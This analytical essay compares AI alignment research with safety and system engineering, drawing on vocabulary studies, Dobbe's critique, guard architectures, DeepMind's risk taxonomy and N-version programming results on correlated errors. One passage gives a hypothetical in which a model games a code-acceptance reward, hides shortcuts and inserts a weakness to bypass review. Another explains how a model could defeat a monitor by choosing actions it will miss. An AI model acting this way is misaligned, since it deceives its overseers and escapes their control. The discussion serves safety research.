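The most recent comparison of vocabularies, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, covers 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. Words about injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition are typical of the ethics papers, while the safety papers favor words about catastrophic risk, software bugs and backdoor attacks. The embedding similarity between the two fields has still risen over the years, mainly because the safety papers have become more like the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making everyone's style more alike.

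The fields also use some of the same words for very different purposes. In ethics papers, "interpretability" often means giving people explanations they can act on, for example to challenge an automated decision, while in safety papers it more often means tracing what happens inside a model to monitor or control it. "Data transparency" means knowing who is accountable for the data in the ethics field, and understanding what a model has memorised in the safety field.

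Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field because they score below 3 out of 4 both for engaging with it and for combining its ideas with their own. A paper can use the other field's concepts or methods and still score below 3, so the figure doesn't show that the two fields are almost completely separate.

Even the disengaged papers have a fair amount in common with the other field. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled each paper with the risks and remedies it covers, 17% of the labels on disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of the labels on disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list. The 95.4% therefore measures how rarely papers discuss the other field, and is a poor measure of how often they work on the same problems.

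The language model GPT-6 Luna classified the papers. In the human check of 272 papers, agreement was slightly lower on how far papers combine the two fields (0.62) than on engagement. Nobody independently checked the labels for risks and remedies.

The study doesn't cover safety engineering. Its ethics papers come from two ethics conferences, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected the safety papers using the rules of *AI Safety for Everyone*, which exclude narrow applications. The strict threshold would also be a problem in a comparison of alignment with safety engineering, because it could class an alignment paper as disengaged for not discussing safety engineering as a field, even if the paper carried out a good hazard analysis.

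### Why word counts mislead

Word counts can make two fields look close when they have little contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data show rising similarity between fields that seldom discuss each other. If alignment and safety engineering were compared this way, shared words such as "reliability" and "risk" would raise their similarity score even where the two fields mean different things by them.

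Word counts can also miss a real connection. A paper on corrigibility and a paper on safe shutdown may deal with much the same problem without sharing a technical term. Toney and Probasco found something similar in their 18 clusters. The phrases that best describe the research on adversarial attacks include none of the 13 terms, although that research is clearly about trustworthy AI.

The two errors can cancel out. Suppose each field has ten characteristic terms, and three of them are the same words in both fields. The Jaccard overlap is 3 divided by 17, or about 0.18. If only one of those three words means the same thing in both fields, but two other pairs of terms are different names for the same idea, the fields still share three ideas. The overlap of 0.18 would then be correct even though two of the three word matches used to calculate it were wrong.

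A better study would start with what the words mean. Two people could sort 100 uses of "reliability" from each field by meaning, without knowing which field each use came from. Someone who knows both fields could also list pairs of terms, such as distribution shift and operational design domain, so that software could treat each pair as a possible match for a person to check.

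## Does separation mean that useful knowledge is being lost?

A low citation rate does no harm if neither field knows anything the other needs. Before calling the gap between alignment research and safety engineering a loss, one has to explain it. The main explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Unequal size: there is so little safety engineering that authors seldom come across it | The gap mostly disappears once a study corrects for size |
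| Specialisation: the fields work on different problems | The gap remains, but experts find few uncited works that authors should have used |
| Neglect: researchers overlook work they could use | Experts find many such works, and researchers keep rediscovering old results |

Unequal size is the easiest explanation to test, using the ratio of actual to expected citations. In the earlier invented example, alignment papers cited engineering a tenth as often as expected by chance, so size alone couldn't explain the gap.

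Specialisation and neglect are harder to tell apart because both push the ratio below 1. Somebody would have to read the papers. For example, a safety engineer could take 100 alignment papers and list, for each one, any older engineering work that would have changed its methods or conclusions. Nobody seems to have done this. Both explanations can also be true, since a field could be right to ignore most of another field and still miss something important.

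### The case that knowledge is being lost

The strongest case comes from Roel Dobbe, who studies AI and system safety at Delft University of Technology. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published a week earlier.

Dobbe's main argument is that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the rules they work under, so nobody can establish it by examining an AI model alone. The International AI Safety Report defines a system as one or more models plus components such as a user interface, which leaves out the user. It defines the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, which Dobbe thinks confuses safety with reliability. Flights can be safe even when an AI weather forecast is wrong, because crews get fresh measurements and know how to react to sudden changes. A face recognition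 system can be highly accurate and still be dangerous if its owner uses it to persecute a minority.

The confusion affects how people work. System safety engineers decide what must not happen in a particular setting, then derive requirements for each part. In the earlier hospital example, the top requirement would be that no patient gets a drug they are allergic to, and the requirements for each AI system would follow from that. Dobbe says AI developers instead take a finished model and add fixes, such as training on human feedback. The fixes may make the model more reliable, but without a particular setting, developers have no safety requirement to check them against.

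Dobbe also applies what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the physical limits that steel places on a mechanical engineer, so programmers can keep adding features and patches until nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, and suggests using simpler models in many safety-critical settings.

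There is some evidence that engineering methods find problems that AI developers miss. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that Jatho and colleagues applied Leveson's method of hazard analysis to a system that monitors prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Alignment researchers don't usually study either kind of system, though.

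The International AI Safety Report calls safety engineering "particularly relevant" and explains that accidents can happen without any component failing. Dobbe welcomes this but points out that the executive summary omits it. Bengio and colleagues also endorsed system safety in 2026, and reported that audits of system and organisational safety were still uncommon among AI organisations. The problem may therefore be that people cite the discipline without using it, which a higher citation rate wouldn't fix.

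*Unsafe at any AUC*, which cites Dobbe, adds that confusing safety with better performance shifts responsibility onto front-line developers and customers. This is a serious charge against the AI industry, but Dobbe was responding to a policy report and doesn't identify an alignment result that would have been different if the researchers had read more engineering.

### Building guards around the model

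Bloomfield and Rushby describe what engineers might build instead. In their terminology, a fault is a cause of failure, such as a design mistake. A fault can put a system into an incorrect internal state, called an error, which can lead to a failure that people outside the system notice. Engineers can try to avoid faults, catch errors before they cause failures, or make failures harmless, for example by stopping a faulty train.

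For the most critical systems, engineers rely mainly on avoiding faults, and may have to show that a system fails less than once in a billion demands. Testing can't realistically show this. Even with no failures at all, 95% confidence requires $n$ tests such that

$$(1-10^{-9})^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \approx 3 \times 10^9$$

At one test per second, that would take about 95 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software. Engineers therefore also need to understand how a system works. Nobody understands a large AI model in this way, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are mostly opaque.

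Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with guards. In a self-driving car, conventional software could check that each planned movement keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. But this guard needs the positions of the other vehicles, and finding those takes AI. They suggest guarding it with a simpler guard, and so on down to parts that engineers can assure in the usual way. Engineers already use similar methods for bought-in software of uncertain quality.

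Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, where they call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and say that people should stop trying. They had presented a version of the engineering case at a UK AI Safety Institute conference in November 2024, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*.

Guards work best when somebody can say what the system must not do. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that when language models write software or do research, it is hard to specify or check for a correct result. Their approach is therefore weakest for the systems that worry alignment researchers most. They also prioritize near-term harms, partly because they consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) remote. AI systems have become much more capable since October 2025, which weakens that part of their case.

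### The case for specialisation

Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind have explained which problems they would leave to safety engineering. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks from AI into four areas:

- misuse: a user gets the system to cause harm
- misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend
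- mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will
- structural risks: harm comes from interactions among people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault

Shah and colleagues assign mistakes to safety engineering. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Citing Leveson, they say that precautions such as safety engineering "suffice to significantly reduce severe risks" of this kind, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper.

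They argue that misalignment is different because "the AI is an adversary". In one of their scenarios, a developer rewards a model for each code change that goes live. The model learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. When it later gets more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a weakness that lets it release code without review.

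An adversary undermines the usual calculations. Suppose a model attempts one harmful action in 10,000 and a monitor misses 1% of them. If the misses are random, one action in a million is harmful and gets through. But if the model can tell which actions the monitor will miss, it can choose only those, and a 1% miss rate offers almost no protection.

Engineering methods also need a specification to check a system against and, ideally, statistics on how often it fails. Shah and colleagues say it is "difficult to design a specification that captures what we want" from an AI system. A developer may reward the wrong thing, or the model may learn a goal that fits the training data but fails in other situations. Developers also have to plan for dangerous capabilities before there is clear evidence of them, so they have no accident records to learn from. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that established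 methods are difficult to apply to machine learning.

These are good reasons why alignment researchers can't simply adopt the engineers' methods, but they don't justify working alone. Shah and colleagues' second line of defence treats the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. They credit the idea to computer security, and it closely resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's guards. If a model might act as a strategic opponent, alignment researchers have reason to borrow from security engineers as well as safety engineers.

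Their account of safety engineering is also rather thin, although they do recommend checking an AI system's actions before it carries them out and moving to higher-stakes uses in stages. Their example of a standard practice is testing, which the dependability researchers consider inadequate on its own.

They also set structural risks aside, judging them too varied and too dependent on new norms and institutions for an AI developer to solve. Many of Dobbe's concerns fall into this category. Developers can sensibly leave these risks to others if others are working on them, but the shortage of system safety audits suggests that often nobody is.

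The two sides disagree less than they seem to about where safety belongs. Shah and colleagues say misalignment is a property of the AI system itself, so examining the model is enough to detect it for specific inputs. Dobbe says safety is a property of the whole system. A model could have a hidden goal regardless of which hospital uses it, while the hospital's safety also depends on its staff and procedures. The distinction isn't absolute, since Shah and colleagues accept that a model may pursue different goals in different settings.

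### An old result about shared errors

If neglect explains the separation, some alignment papers should arrive at old engineering results without citing them. One possible example concerns redundancy, the use of several systems to catch one another's mistakes.

N-version programming dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. If each of three versions fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and the failures are independent, the majority output is wrong on about $3p^2$ of inputs. For $p = 0.001$, that is three inputs in a million. But if a tenth of each version's failures come from inputs on which all three fail, the majority output is wrong on about 100 inputs in a million, over 30 times as many.

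Companies were already relying on the independence assumption when Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and the Swedish railways used the same approach for signals.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether radar reflections come from an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

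If program $i$ fails at a rate $p_i$, independence predicts that at least two programs fail on the same input with probability

$$P_m = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j)$$

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But joint failures were far more common than the formula predicts, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately.

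Knight and Leveson presented the result in July 1985 and published it in a journal in January 1986. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Later activity took place mostly among people who work on safety-critical systems, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

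A similar idea appeared in AI oversight research in February 2025. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or train another, which works badly if both make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

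Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues warn of "safety risks from correlated failures".

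The later paper addresses the same basic question as Knight and Leveson, 39 years after them, but does not cite their work. It also does not cite Eckhardt and Lee or Littlewood and Miller, who developed the theory of why separately written programs fail together.

It is reasonable to call this a rediscovery only of the general point that separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors. The trend with capability and the effects on grading and training are new. Machine learning has also had a literature on combining models with different errors since the 1990s, so the idea need not have come from engineering. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) were also working on the question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose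 among the wrong answers at random.

Goel and colleagues would still have needed to run their experiments if they had known the 1986 result, since nobody could infer the behaviour of language models from student programs. The older literature might have been more useful for deciding what to do next. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, started from that literature and repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Those 48 had 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

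Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers 224 programming problems, found that groups of three gained 43% of the reliability that independence would give. The share was below 30% when one model wrote all the versions.

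These results suggest that using another company's model as a monitor probably helps, but that both models may still make the same mistake if they work from the same ambiguous instructions. An alignment team that knew only about similarity between models might change the monitor and leave the instructions ambiguous.

This loss is modest, and one example chosen because it fits is weak evidence of general neglect. A proper test would be to list perhaps 20 engineering results in advance, look for later alignment papers on the same ideas, and count how many cite the originals. The paper by Bowkis and colleagues would be evidence against neglect, because it discusses a similar problem of shared assumptions and cites Bloomfield and Rushby.

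### What borrowing costs and what separation protects

Research on science in general suggests that a little borrowing from distant fields can greatly increase a paper's impact. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, analysed the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. Papers that combined mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones were the most likely to be highly cited, at nearly twice the average rate. An alignment paper with 48 machine-learning references and two well-chosen engineering ones would fit that pattern. However, citations measure attention, not usefulness, and the pattern may exist because good researchers read more widely.

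Borrowing also takes time. In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), a study of almost 900 scientists, Erin Leahey and colleagues found that those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers, though their papers attracted more citations. Newcomers can also misunderstand the other field, as in an alignment paper's disputed reading of a Ministry of Defence standard.

There is also an argument for keeping communities apart. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods while learning from one another's results. When every scientist saw everyone else's results, a run of unlucky ones could lead the whole group to abandon the better method. Groups with fewer connections took longer to settle on a method but more often chose the better one. In later simulations, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin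 Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that this advantage holds only in a fairly narrow range of conditions, when the better method is hard to identify.

Alignment may well be such a problem. If alignment researchers had accepted that aligning opaque models is intractable, few people would now be trying to do it. If engineers had left the problem to alignment researchers, fewer people would be designing guards that don't depend on alignment. As long as both approaches continue, a mistake by one field doesn't stop work on the other approach.

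But the students in the 1986 experiment weren't allowed to share their work and still made the same mistakes, so separation doesn't guarantee independent thinking. N-version programming also depends on comparing the versions' outputs, which two fields can't do if they never read each other's results. The fields could keep their methods separate and still review each other's finished work, as the York engineers did with alignment safety cases.
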